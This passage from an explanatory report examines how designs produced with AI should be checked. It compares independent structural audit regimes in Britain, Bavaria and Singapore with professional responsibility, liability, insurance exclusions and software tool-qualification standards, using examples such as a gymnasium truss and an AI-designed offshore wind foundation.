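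The rest of the statement supports this reading. Licensees keep ultimate responsibility for decisions, and they oversee and validate all critical processes. AI-generated results should be verifiable, with clear documentation of methods, data sources and assumptions. These records would make an audit much easier, but NCEES does not ask anyone to send them to an auditor. A licensing board could still decide that "independent" means "by somebody else", as the word often does in engineering, but it would be adding a requirement that NCEES could easily have included and did not.

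The statement does not bind engineers by itself either. NCEES asks its member boards to develop specific guidelines or rules on the responsible use of AI. Idaho's board circulated the text on 23 January 2026 for licensees' "awareness and consideration", noting that it had not been adopted into Idaho law or rule and that more guidance or regulation might follow. The guidelines of the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors are more detailed, but they also hold the licensee fully responsible, regardless of how much AI assisted, and do not involve a second engineer.

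### Audits that apply whoever made the design

Britain, Singapore and the German state of Bavaria have required independent audits of certain structures for decades. These requirements apply whether a person or an AI system produced the design.

| | Britain: Category 3 check | Bavaria: checking engineer | Singapore: accredited checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A complex highway structure, or one with a listed feature such as a span over 50 m or a novel design | A special building, such as a school, that meets the code's criteria for a structural check | All building works except those that the regulations list as minor |
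| Auditor's tasks | Analyse the design separately and check the drawings and specification | Check that the structural calculations are complete and correct, then spot-check construction | Perform original calculations for the key structural elements and report on them |
| Who appoints the auditor | The designer proposes a firm and the highway authority agrees | The building authority | The developer |
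| Who pays | Left to the contracts | The applicant, through a fee fixed by law | Normally the developer |

### Britain's Category 3 check

Between 1969 and 1971 four steel box-girder bridges failed during construction: over the Danube in Vienna, at Milford Haven in Wales, over the Yarra in Melbourne and at Koblenz in Germany. A box girder is a hollow beam made of thin steel plates, which can buckle if the designer misjudges the forces in them. The collapse in Melbourne killed 35 people. The British government set up an inquiry under the physicist Alec Merrison, and its report changed how Britain approves bridges.

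Standards for Highways, which publishes the rules for Britain's main roads, describes those changes in its document CG 300. The ministry would still examine design criteria and methods, but instead of examining computations it would require a certificate that somebody had independently checked the design and the computations. That division of work survives. Under the February 2025 version of CG 300, since superseded, the highway authority agrees the basis of the design at the start, including the loads and the methods of analysis, and does not review detailed calculations even if the designer submits them.

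The required independence of the check rises with the risk. Structures fall into four categories, 0 to 3, according to the consequences of failure, the complexity of the design and its whole-life cost. For Categories 0 and 1, which include simple spans under 20 metres, another engineer from the design team may do the check. Category 2 requires a separate team, which may belong to the same firm, and Category 3 requires a separate organisation. Features that trigger Category 3 include movable bridges, suspension systems, difficult foundations, critical parts that are hard to inspect, and "unconventional, novel or esoteric design aspects". An unfamiliar bridge design produced by an optimiser would probably qualify under the last criterion, although it was not written with AI in mind.

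The checkers must build their own analytical models and may not exchange calculation sheets with the designers. The two teams may talk to make sure their results are comparable, but they need not use the same method. If they cannot settle a disagreement, it goes to the highway authority. Construction cannot start until the authority has accepted the certificates. The checkers also take responsibility for the accuracy and suitability of every program they use, but CG 300 does not require them to use a different program from the designers'.

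The checkers do share the agreed basis of the design with the designers. If that basis left out a load, both analyses could leave it out. CG 300 addresses this by requiring the checker to agree to the basis before the authority does, and by requiring a report on anything in it that needs to change.

The weakest part of the arrangement is how the checker is appointed. The designer proposes the checker, and the authority must agree, based on the checker's experience and competence. CG 300 does not specify who pays the checker. If the designer hires the checking firm directly, that firm has a commercial reason to avoid challenging the design.

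### Germany's checking engineers

Bavaria's building ministry, the Bayerisches Staatsministerium für Wohnen, Bau und Verkehr (2024), describes its system as an application of the four-eyes principle, in which a second person reviews the structural calculations. The requirement depends mainly on a building's size and use. Under *Art. 62a Standsicherheitsnachweis* of the Bayerische Bauordnung, the state building code, it covers all buildings in the two highest of five classes, as well as smaller buildings, bridges and grandstands that meet a list of criteria. Single-storey buildings can be exempt only if their clear spans are 12 metres or less.

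For ordinary buildings, the client hires a *Prüfsachverständiger*, a recognised expert who certifies the calculations and does not have to follow the client's instructions. For special buildings, a legal category that includes schools, the building authority either checks the calculations itself or assigns the job to a public checking office or a *Prüfingenieur*, a private engineer who acts on the authority's behalf.

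The state's ordinance on these auditors, the Bayerisches Staatsministerium des Innern's *Verordnung über die Prüfingenieure, Prüfämter und Prüfsachverständigen im Bauwesen* (2007), requires candidates to have above-average ability and at least ten years of relevant work, including at least five preparing structural calculations. An examination committee judges the candidates, who may retake a failed examination twice. Recognition ends at 70. Auditors may not take a job if they, their employees or their business partners have already worked on the building in another role. They must also monitor construction, because a builder's mistake, such as leaving out a brace, can make a building unsafe even if the calculations are sound.

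Bavaria goes furthest in separating the auditor from the person who pays. *Vollzug der Verordnung über die Prüfingenieure, Prüfämter und Prüfsachverständigen im Bauwesen* (2025), a circular from the Bayerisches Staatsministerium für Wohnen, Bau und Verkehr, sets out how building authorities choose an engineer to check a special building. The authority alone decides, ignoring the wishes of the client, architect and structural designer, and it shares the work evenly among the engineers in the region. A report that the client commissioned beforehand is invalid. Once the check has begun, the authority may replace the engineer only for an important reason, which does not include the client's preference for someone else.

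The client still pays, because the authority recovers the fee from the applicant, but cannot negotiate the amount. The ordinance forbids discounts, and engineers may not even answer a client looking for the cheapest check. The basic fee depends on the value of the building and the difficulty of its structure. An auditor who has to run a comparison model of a complex three-dimensional structure can charge up to 75% more for checking the calculations. The fee for checking a roof would stay the same even if AI made its design almost free, which protects the audit from the price pressure that supporters of a mandate fear.

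The system used to be broader. Until the mid-1990s, Dieckert writes, the authorities checked structures through their own staff or appointed engineers. The states then introduced simplified procedures to make administration leaner. Independent audits take time and money, and even a country with a strong tradition of them has cut back.

### Singapore's accredited checkers

Singapore began requiring independent checks of structural designs in 1989, three years after the six-storey Hotel New World collapsed and killed 33 people. The inquiry found that the structural design had left out the building's own weight. A second engineer who calculated the loads from scratch would have had a good chance of catching the error.

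In Singapore, a developer needs an accredited checker for building works unless the regulations provide otherwise. The *Building Control Act 1989* (Singapore Statutes Online, 1989) defines major building works as all those that are not minor, and minor works as those that the regulations specifically exempt from needing an accredited checker's certificate. A British bridge, by contrast, needs an outside firm only if it meets one of the Category 3 criteria.

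Singapore Statutes Online's *Building Control (Accredited Checkers and Accredited Checking Organisations) Regulations* (1989) set out the checker's tasks in unusual detail. The checker must perform original calculations to determine whether the key structural elements are adequate, check the design loads, analyse every column and connection, and consider the sideways stability of long steel trusses. The checker must also establish the assumptions and limitations of the computer program used for the structural analysis. That wording predates language models, but it would naturally extend to an AI agent that had set up and run the solver.

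At the end, the checker signs a certificate that, as far as they know, the key structural elements in the plans are adequate, and attaches the calculations. Because the authority receives these calculations along with the conclusion, it can see whether the checker did the work.

The developer appoints the checker, according to the current text of the Act in LawPlayer's *Duties of developers*. Above a set project value, the checker must belong to an accredited checking organisation, which has to employ several other engineers and carry more insurance. The Building and Construction Authority's *Register of Accredited Checkers In Accredited Checking Organisations* (2026) confirms that such checkers may act on projects of any value.

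Singapore relies on penalties, whereas Bavaria relies on how checkers are appointed. Under Singapore's *Building Control Act 1989*, in the version in force in January 2022, a checker who fails to check the plans and calculations as required faces a fine of up to 100,000 Singapore dollars, up to two years in prison, or both. Certifying plans in which the checker has a professional or financial interest is also a crime, and a spouse's interest can count. The checking fee itself does not count as a financial interest. This exception is hard to avoid if the developer hires the checker, but it leaves the developer free to prefer a checker with a reputation for being easy to satisfy, and the Act relies on the threat of prison to discourage that.

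The three mandates show that governments can define an independent audit precisely enough to enforce it, without needing to know how the designer or the designer's software arrived at the result. They do not show how many errors auditors find, which has to be judged from the record of audits in practice.

### AI-drafted documents in nuclear licensing

The nuclear industry has some of the strictest rules on checking designs, and its companies have begun to use AI to write documents for regulators. In the United States, Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations requires someone other than the original designer to verify a safety-related design, though the verifier may work for the same organisation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then reviews the application. Its regulations make the applicant responsible for providing complete and accurate information, even if an AI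 system wrote the text.

In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory announced that it would use Microsoft's AI technology to generate the engineering and safety analysis reports that accompany applications for construction permits and operating licences, with people refining the drafts. Two months earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order directing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to set fixed deadlines, including a maximum of 18 months for a final decision on an application to build and operate a new reactor. Applicants may soon be able to produce documents much faster, while reviewers have less time to read them.

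In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objected to this use of AI. It argued that a licence application is the result of a safety process and that producing the paperwork faster is no substitute for that process. Engineers who have to write down why a reactor can survive the loss of a pump sometimes discover that they do not know. If AI writes the explanation, that gap in their knowledge could go unnoticed.

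How serious this is depends on what the AI system writes. Copying a verified temperature into the right chapter is clerical work, and a reviewer can check the number against the original. But if the system writes an argument that the loss of the pump is tolerable, that argument is part of the safety case. An engineer who verifies the pump calculation under Appendix B might never examine it. The NRC's staff are independent of the applicant, but they begin with the applicant's documents. Supporters of mandatory audit would conclude that the independent check has to cover the AI-written reasoning as well as the design. The applicant's engineers could do this before submission, without a new federal rule.

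### Equally risky designs by people

An obvious objection to requiring audits for AI-derived designs is that people make dangerous mistakes too. People designed the box-girder bridges and the Hotel New World, which all collapsed. A rule based only on a design's origin would require an outside auditor for a two-metre steel beam over a school door if an AI system had sized it, but might not require one for a stadium roof designed by hand. This is quite possible in the United States, where only some jurisdictions require outside peer review, mostly for tall or unusual buildings.

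Supporters can reply that AI brings risks of its own. An engineer who misunderstands drifting snow repeats the mistake on their own projects, but a popular AI tool with the same gap could repeat it in hundreds of roofs in one winter, at firms that have no contact with each other. If AI lets each engineer produce several times as many designs, the number of errors could also rise even if the error rate fell. For example, an office that completes 50 designs a year, with serious errors at a rate of 4 per 100 designs, makes 2 such errors a year. If AI halves the rate but the office completes 200 designs, it makes 4.

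These are good reasons to pay attention to AI, but not to ignore other sources of error. Conventional solvers and shared spreadsheets can spread a mistake in the same way, and a school roof collapse is just as harmful when a person made the error. The objection therefore succeeds against a mandate triggered only by the use of AI. It does not show that AI-derived designs should go unaudited, since the gap in the auditing of human designs is just as good a reason to audit those too.

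CG 300 suggests a way to combine the two. A simple British structure normally moves up to Category 2, which requires a separate checking team, if its designer wants to depart from the published standards. A regulator could grade the audit of every design by size, consequences and novelty, and raise it one grade if AI was used. If the gymnasium's thirty-metre truss carried a road and had a conventional shape, it would ordinarily fall into Category 2, and its checkers could come from the designer's own firm. If an AI system had designed it, the check would move up a grade and go to another firm.

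## The case that professional responsibility already covers AI

A regulator that wants stricter audits for AI-derived designs has to define AI and then find out which designers used it. People who think existing professional responsibility is enough would avoid both problems by adding no rule. A licensed engineer has to seal a gymnasium's drawings, may seal only work under their responsible charge, and can be sued or lose their licence for sealing carelessly. An engineer who seals an AI-derived truss without considering uneven snow has already failed in that duty, so a special rule for AI would only repeat the existing prohibition.

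Licensing law regulates what engineers do, so legislatures do not have to rewrite it whenever the tools change. The ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has dealt with new tools before. NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025) recalls a 1990 case about computer-aided drafting and design, which the board described at the time as revolutionary. The board held that engineers could seal such drawings if they had prepared them or had directed and controlled the people who did. If a special rule had been written for that software, it would now cover almost every drawing in the country. In 1998 the board considered an engineer who bought a design package on CD-ROM and began offering services in a field where the engineer had no experience. It found this unethical because technology must not replace engineering judgement, and that reasoning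 applies equally well to a chatbot.

A rule that names a technology must also define what it covers. The Texas licensing board describes AI software as using machine learning to simulate human intelligence. NASA's shape optimiser probably falls outside that description because it is not a trained model, yet it determines the whole shape of a part. A duty to control and check the work applies whether or not the optimiser counts as AI. ASCE's code of ethics takes the same approach, with a duty for engineers to consider the capabilities and limitations of "current and emerging technologies". Tara Hoke, ASCE's general counsel, applies that clause to AI and warns that overreliance may tempt engineers to exceed their competence.

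### Responsible charge in California

Section 404.1 of the California Code of Regulations defines "responsible charge" by how much control an engineer must keep over the work. Only the engineer may make decisions about projects that could endanger life, health, property or public welfare.

Under a practical test in the same section, the engineer who signs the documents must be able to answer questions from other licensed engineers who are fully competent in the field. The questions may concern the design criteria, methods of analysis, choice of materials or cost of alternatives, and the answers must leave little doubt that the engineer understands the work. The engineer need not defend each decision as if in court, but must show that they "made, or reviewed and approved" it and knew enough to do so.

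For the gymnasium, a competent questioner would ask why the central diagonals are so thin and what happens to them when snow covers half the roof. An engineer who had worked through the load cases could answer, even if the AI system had proposed the arrangement, but one who forwarded the truss design unread could not. California engineers therefore already have a duty to know the rationale for a design, although they do not need an explanation of how the model produced it. This duty differs from mandatory explanation mainly in timing, because nobody has to ask these questions before the roof is built.

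California also lets an engineer take over a project when the original engineer is unavailable, or adapt an earlier design to a new site. The successor must exercise the same control and accept responsibility for the engineering decisions. Adopting a truss that an AI system proposed is similar, except that the engineer who adopts it is the only professional answerable for the design. The original engineer normally stays responsible for earlier work, but an AI system holds no licence.

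### Boards and societies that treat AI as a tool

The clearest official statement of this position is the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software* (2024). After many licensees asked about AI, the board concluded that it is a tool engineers may use under three conditions, each citing existing board rules. Licensees must review the output for completeness, accuracy and consistency with accepted engineering principles. They should not use AI on projects outside their established competence, and they must protect clients' confidential data.

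In November 2024, the board adopted an opinion that the existing law and rules "adequately address" AI "at this time", and promised to update the opinion as warranted. That was well before an AI agent redesigned a stent. The conditions still make sense for such an agent, but reviewing its output takes much more work than reviewing a paragraph or a beam calculation.

Policy Statement 573 (ASCE, 2024) also holds that civil engineers must keep responsibility for planning, design and public safety, because AI "cannot be held accountable" and cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement. North Carolina's guidelines and NCEES's position statement likewise leave full responsibility with the licensee. These documents establish who is responsible for the design, but say much less about how thoroughly that person must check it.

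Florida's licensing board has been more openly uneasy. Its executive director, Raybon, writes in *Artificial intelligence and the engineer* that Florida law is clear that only a licensed engineer in responsible charge can take responsibility for engineering work. Yet Raybon also writes that the state's regulatory framework "wasn't built to handle" changes such as AI and remote work. Raybon asks whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something an algorithm produced, but offers no test for deciding.

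California's Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists (2026) restated the principle when it opposed AB 2287, a bill that would have protected contractors from discipline for using "technologies, tools, and equipment" in construction work. In the papers for its July meeting, the board explains that it regulates the practice of engineering, whatever tools people use, and does not regulate or license the tools themselves. A law that excuses conduct because of the tool would depart from that principle as much as a law that punishes it.

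The same board still wanted another AI bill, SB 1011, to mention engineers. The bill would have required the state's utilities regulator to set standards for AI in gas and electricity companies. When amendments in April removed its references to review by licensed engineers, the board voted 11 to 0 to oppose the bill unless the legislature amended it. The bill's author had it moved to the inactive file later in May. The board's two positions are compatible, but the second vote suggests boards do not always trust general licensing law to keep engineers involved once an industry adopts AI.

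### NSPE ethics case 24-02

NSPE's ethics board has applied these principles to AI in more detail than the licensing boards have. In its case 24-02, Engineer A, a licensed environmental engineer, is preparing a report on a groundwater contaminant and plans and specifications for changes to groundwater infrastructure, both for the same client. The report includes an analysis of data from the site of the planned changes, which Engineer A has monitored for over a year. Engineer A has strong technical skills but little confidence as a writer, and used to rely on a mentor, Engineer B, to review drafts. Engineer B has retired, so Engineer A uses AI for both jobs, using a newly released drafting tool that Engineer A has not used before.

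Engineer A checks the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for phrases that the software might have copied. Engineer A gives the plans only a cursory review and makes some adjustments for the site. Engineer A does not mention AI to the client for either document. The client finds the report satisfactory, except that it reads as if two people wrote it. In the plans, the client finds misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local regulations require.

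| | The report | The plans and specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer A's review | Thorough | Cursory |
| Control of the work | Kept under Engineer A's direction and control | Engineer A did not maintain responsible charge |
| Other faults | Client's information uploaded without permission; technical citations missing | Errors that could have created safety hazards and broken regulations |
| The ethics board's conclusion | Partly ethical, partly unethical | Using AI was acceptable, but misusing it this way was unethical |

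The board is less clear about disclosure. In its discussion, it reasons that Engineer A should have disclosed the use of AI under the duty to give credit for engineering work, because AI shaped both documents so much. But it concludes that there is no professional or ethical obligation to tell the client unless the contract requires it, and only encourages engineers to consider doing so. Practitioners disagree too. Kassabian and Lim (2024), an engineer and a construction lawyer, oppose routine disclosure because engineers already use many kinds of software without announcing it and would find it hard to say exactly where AI contributed. Mark Blankenship, who co-chairs an AI subcommittee at the American Council of Engineering Companies (ACEC), recommends telling clients, according to *AI Risks Get Real* (Greengard, 2025). A rule that applies when engineers use AI would need them to disclose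 that use, which NSPE leaves optional.

Case 24-02 supports the view that existing rules are sufficient, because the ethics board could condemn the careless plans without any clause about AI. But it also shows the weakness of relying on those rules, because Engineer A was already responsible for the plans and still sent them out with errors, which the client found. A school district with no engineers on its staff might have missed them.

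### Why an auditor cannot take responsible charge

NSPE defines responsible charge as active engagement in the engineering process "from conception to completion". The engineer must make the engineering decisions or supervise the people who make them. Reviewing finished documents without having been involved in the design does not count.

Suppose an AI agent designs a whole gymnasium roof overnight and a licensed engineer checks it the next morning. Under NSPE's definition, that engineer is not in responsible charge, however good the check. A rule requiring an independent audit would still leave nobody in responsible charge, because the auditor takes no part in producing the design. If the auditor joined early enough to direct the design, the audit would no longer be independent.

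An audit rule therefore has to keep the designing engineer's duties and add the auditor's. NSPE compares using AI to supervising an intern. The engineer sets guidelines and constraints, challenges the recommendations, and accepts the result only after understanding it. For the roof, that would mean choosing the supports and load cases before the agent starts, and questioning the arrangement it proposes before it sizes the members.

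It is unclear how much early involvement is enough. In case 24-02, the ethics board accepted that the report was under Engineer A's direction and control, mainly because of the thorough review afterwards, although Engineer A had also gathered the information and refined the prompts. California's phrase "reviewed and approved" is looser than NSPE's definition, but the same section requires the engineer to exercise control and direction. Participants in the ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), a study based on 21 interviews, agreed with NSPE that responsible charge goes beyond reviewing final deliverables. The difference between these wordings will matter more as AI agents complete more of a design in one run.

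### Liability and the standard of care

Civil liability is supposed to make engineers careful by making them pay for harm their carelessness causes. A court normally judges an engineer by the standard of care, which is the skill and care that a reasonably competent engineer would use in similar circumstances. An engineer cannot avoid liability by blaming the software. But engineers are not automatically liable for every error, because the person suing usually has to prove that the work fell below the standard.

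The standard of care depends partly on what other engineers do, and practice with AI is still developing. ACEC's committee published voluntary guidelines in 2024, which it said were not a standard of care. The lawyers and insurers in the ACEC Research Institute's study consistently said that liability comes from failing to review AI output properly, rather than from using AI. Participants advised firms to record why they made each engineering decision instead of logging every exchange with an AI tool. A couple of them said that litigation over AI-assisted engineering was beginning. The standard could also rise to include using AI, and courts could eventually ask why a firm did not use it to check its work. The institute chose its 21 participants for their varied expertise, so the study shows what informed people expect rather than how most firms behave or what courts will decide.

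The makers of AI tools are mostly outside this system. Kassabian and Lim expect software companies to protect themselves with "rock-solid" terms of use that disclaim all liability for the output and require the user to verify it. Defenders of existing responsibility can accept this because it leaves one identifiable person with a strong reason to check the output. But it also gives a toolmaker little legal reason to correct a fault, even though it could do so for hundreds of firms at once and each engineer can only catch the fault in one design.

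In its position statement on AI, NSPE would apply the standards of professional engineering licensure to people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety. This would extend professional responsibility well beyond the engineer who seals the drawings, and would help with manufactured products such as stents, which usually carry no engineer's seal. NSPE also wants these AI systems to be transparent and explainable.

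Even a firm that is fully liable may not bear the full cost of its mistakes. Suppose skipping a check on the gymnasium roof saves a design firm $3,000 but adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collapse that causes $20 million of harm. The firm has $1 million in assets and $5 million of insurance.

| Who bears the loss | If the roof collapses | Expected cost of skipping the check |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | $1 million | $1,000 |
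| Its insurer | $5 million | $5,000 |
| The victims and the school district | $14 million | $14,000 |

The check is worthwhile for society because it costs $3,000 and prevents $20,000 of expected harm. For the firm, however, skipping it saves $3,000 and costs only $1,000. The engineer may still do the check out of conscience, concern for reputation or fear of losing a licence. The insurer also has a financial reason to insist on it, if it asks how the firm checks its work.

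### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

NSPE's *Looking Ahead for 2026 Professional Liability Trends* (2025) summarises a survey of insurers that cover engineers and architects against claims over their professional work. Most had not yet made AI part of their underwriting criteria, but they were beginning to ask firms how they supervised and reviewed AI-assisted work. The insurers recommended written policies on AI use and reported that insufficient oversight of less experienced staff had become a common cause of losses large enough to reach policy limits. An AI system that works faster than anyone can supervise could cause the same problem.

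Premiums do not yet provide much evidence about AI. Most of the 17 insurers that the broker Ames & Gough surveyed for 2025 planned to raise rates, according to Insurance Journal's *Inflation, Rising Claim Costs, Riskier Business Reasons Cited for Rate Increases* (2025). A year later, 73% of 15 insurers planned modest increases, according to Insurance Business's *Most A&E liability insurers plan rate hikes in 2026*. Both groups mentioned AI along with rising claim costs and economic uncertainty, so it is unclear how much of the increase was due to AI. A general increase also does not reward a firm for checking AI output more carefully than its competitors do.

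Some insurers have prepared to exclude AI altogether. Verisk, whose standard forms many US insurers use, issued optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. One applies to injuries and damage from products and completed work, which could affect the maker of an AI-designed bracket. Engineering firms usually insure design errors under a separate professional liability policy, a type of errors-and-omissions cover, so a broader clause from the insurer Berkley affects them more. It excludes claims over the use of AI from several kinds of policy, including errors-and-omissions cover. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, of the law firm Slaughter and May, write that other insurers are considering more targeted approaches.

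It is still uncertain how many firms these exclusions will affect. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that a Verisk executive who helped write the company's forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them, and that no leading court case had settled how to interpret AI exclusions. The lawyer Alana McMullin expected insurers to adopt some version of the exclusions quickly, but thought some would prefer to cover AI for an extra premium.

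If an insurer excludes AI from a policy, the definition of AI matters again. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes Verisk's definition as a system trained on data that can "create content or responses". A language model that sizes trusses clearly fits, a conventional shape optimiser does not, and a surrogate that predicts stresses is arguable. A victim's compensation could depend on how such a system is classified. In the gymnasium example, an exclusion would move the insurer's $5 million share of the loss to the victims and the school district. The insurer would then have no reason to ask about the firm's checks, although the firm would have to pay for smaller claims itself and might become more careful.

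### Whether responsibility changes behaviour beforehand

The prospect of a lawsuit or disciplinary hearing after a collapse protects pupils only if it makes engineers check their designs now. Some firms have responded this way. Thornton Tomasetti, for example, made checks compulsory. But NCSEA, the structural engineers' council, has found that some firms ban AI, some strongly encourage it, and others have no policy. Without clear rules, employees often turn to personal chatbot accounts. These firms have broadly similar professional duties, so the duties alone have not produced consistent precautions.

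Engineers also need enough time to meet this responsibility. One version of California's SB 1011 would have required utilities to ensure that people who review AI systems have relevant expertise, sufficient time and information, and the authority to reject a result without being penalized. Under licensing law, engineers should refuse to seal work they have not controlled, but a junior engineer with forty AI-derived truss designs to approve by Friday may find that hard.

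Discipline corrects bad habits slowly. The Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists completed 449 complaint investigations in the year to June 2026. It closed 60% without action and referred 36% for a citation and 4%, or 17 cases, for formal discipline. The 29 disciplinary decisions that took effect that year came an average of 841 days after the investigation opened, and a firm could finish many more roofs in that time. Complaints also reach a board one project at a time, so it might not notice that several firms had made the same mistake with the same tool. Greengard reports that one client received proposals from two engineering firms that differed by only five words, which suggests how easily firms could duplicate a mistake.

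Published cases of engineers disciplined over AI-derived plans are hard to find, if any exist, but lawyers have been disciplined over filings that contained AI errors. *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order Involving Hallucinated Cites* (Nikolaidis, 2026) describes how the US patent office publicly reprimanded a patent attorney in August 2026 for filing a chart with citations that AI had invented. In *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney* (2026), the Board of Immigration Appeals suspended a lawyer for six months, matching a federal appeals court's suspension, for filing a brief with AI hallucinations and making false statements to the court about using AI. Both authorities punished what the lawyer had submitted or said, and neither needed to forbid AI to do so. Defenders of existing responsibility expect engineering boards to act the same way.

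The scarcity of engineering cases does not show that engineers are using AI safely. A judge or opposing lawyer can look up a citation in minutes, but an undersized diagonal member may stand for years before a snowfall heavy enough to make it fail. Even then, the drawings may not show that AI was used, and a board might discipline the engineer for negligence without mentioning AI.

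## The case for judging the design by calculation, test and proof

An undersized diagonal member is equally weak whether a person or an AI system sized it. Some engineers and researchers would therefore demand evidence about the product itself, regardless of how it was designed. Such a rule needs no definition of AI and works even if the designer does not disclose using it.

This position has an answer to the gymnasium truss whose optimiser had seen only even snow. Supporters of mandatory explanation argue that a reviewer who does not know the design rationale cannot pick the dangerous load case out of millions. But a reviewer can work out the worst case from the structure alone. Suppose a patch of snow of weight P lies on the left half of the roof, at a distance x from the left wall. The right wall carries Px/L of that weight, and this force has to cross the middle of the truss to get there.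 Snow on the right half produces shear in the opposite direction, so it can only cancel some of the first. The largest shear at mid-span must therefore come from full snow on one half and none on the other. Adding up the patches gives the same shear as the half-loaded roof did earlier:

V = ∫ (wx/L) dx, from x = 0 to L/2, = wL/8 = 22.5 kN

That result covers every possible pattern of snow up to 6 kN per metre, including patterns that nobody has thought of. It does not cover heavier snow, so if a drift against a taller wall next door exceeds that load, the diagonal may buckle even though the mathematics is correct.

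### Validated accuracy in medicine and engineering

The philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument about medical AI in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Treatments based on plausible explanations, however, have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that this was false. London concludes that where causes are poorly understood, careful testing of a system's accuracy matters more than an explanation, and that choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to understand can lead to deaths. He therefore disagrees with Rudin, who prefers readable models. London would also restrict each system to the specific tasks for which it has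 been validated.

A review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against opaque algorithms that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

The argument applies to engineering only in part, mainly because structural engineers understand causes well enough to explain their decisions, as London himself points out. Any competent engineer can explain why a truss needs diagonals, whereas how lithium stabilizes mood is still not fully understood.

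Validation also works differently in medicine, where a clinical trial counts outcomes in many patients. If n independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, a rule of thumb that Tan cites in discussing how to accept AI output statistically. A manufacturer that tested 300 stents without a fracture could claim a failure rate below 1%, but it would need three million tests to claim a rate below one in a million. The school district has only one roof, so its engineers have to rely on calculation, which depends on the causal theory that the doctors in London's argument lacked.

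London's argument fits surrogates best. Engineers can compare a surrogate with a solver on thousands of new shapes, then limit its use to similar shapes, much as a regulator approves a drug for particular illnesses.

### When a design tool needs qualification

Safety standards for software already apply the principle to tools. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the American and European standards bodies, explains the rule in an informal paper, *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020). Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, and its companion DO-330, a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a step the standard requires and nobody verifies its output. Most projects do not qualify their compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, because engineers test the compiled software anyway. Pothon writes that the verification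 can combine reviews, analyses and checks by other tools.

Suppose a language model writes code for an airliner's flight controls, where a failure could be catastrophic. The engineers first ask whether they are relying on the model to meet any of the standard's objectives. They then ask whether it could introduce an error or only fail to detect one. Finally, they ask whether anyone verifies its output independently.

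| What the language model does | What the engineers do | Qualification needed |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests ways to organise the code | Write the code themselves | None |
| Writes the code | Review and test it as the standard requires | None |
| Writes the code | Skip the review of the code against the design | Highest of five levels, with 76 objectives |
| Looks for errors in the code | Drop their own review | One of the two lowest levels; the lowest has 14 objectives |

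A general-purpose language model would struggle to reach the highest level. A toolmaker can leave out evidence of how it developed the tool only at the lowest level. At the other four, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, the tools used to build the tool may also need qualification if nobody verifies their output. In practice, the standard lets a language model draft flight software, but something else must verify the draft. The last row is surprisingly lenient. DO-330 dates from 2011, when a checking tool was normally a conventional program that would miss the same error every time.

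Under ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for cars, engineers assess whether a malfunction in a tool could introduce an error or let one through, and how confident they are that they would prevent or detect that error. A tool needs no qualification if that confidence is high, according to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools*. Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA support for ISO 26262 tool qualification* explains that both assessments depend on how a project uses the tool, so the same AI system could need qualification on one project and not on another.

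IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts support tools into three classes by how they could affect the final software. UL (2024), a testing and certification company, lists a long history of successful use as one kind of evidence for trusting a tool. Such a history will be hard to build for a language model that its vendor replaces every few months.

None of these standards covers a roof, but their reasoning is easy to apply to one. An agent that proposes a truss would need no qualification if an engineer then analysed the truss with a solver. A surrogate that replaced the solver would need qualification, because the engineer would be relying on its numbers. This approach places trust in the check instead of the designer, so it depends on the quality of the check.

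### A floating wind turbine foundation

In *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) tried this approach on the floating foundation of a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine. A language model selects which conventional program to run next and reads the results. An optimiser coupled to a structural solver, CalculiX, finds an efficient arrangement of material. The system scales the arrangement up to the size of the turbine, and a second optimiser sets the diameters and thicknesses of the steel tubes. Another program, Zwind, simulates the turbine in wind and waves.

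If a result breaks a limit, the system changes the inputs and runs the step again. The foundation may tilt by no more than 5 degrees on average in operation and 10 degrees at most. No member may carry more than its permitted load, and the structure's natural frequency must not be close to the rotor's frequency. Fatigue damage over 25 years must stay below a third of the amount at which a weld would be expected to fail under the design rules.

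The researchers compared the result with TuQiang, a 20-megawatt demonstration project that took more than 200 researchers and engineers two years to develop.

| | AI-derived foundation | TuQiang | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel per megawatt | 255.5 tonnes | 278 tonnes | 8.1% |
| Capital cost per kilowatt | 18,197 yuan | 19,800 yuan | 8.1% |

That is about 450 tonnes of steel over the whole foundation. The comparison was not on equal terms, though, because TuQiang's chief scientist and the chief engineer of its foundation both co-wrote the paper, and TuQiang was one of the 11 existing projects the researchers used to calibrate the system's scoring.

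The team submitted the design to the China Classification Society, which sets technical rules for ships and offshore structures and checks compliance with them. The society's expert panel sent three rounds of questions, first on the overall rationale and stability, then on strength and fatigue, and finally on the moorings and extreme conditions. The team answered with further analyses and changes to the design, and the society granted approval in principle.

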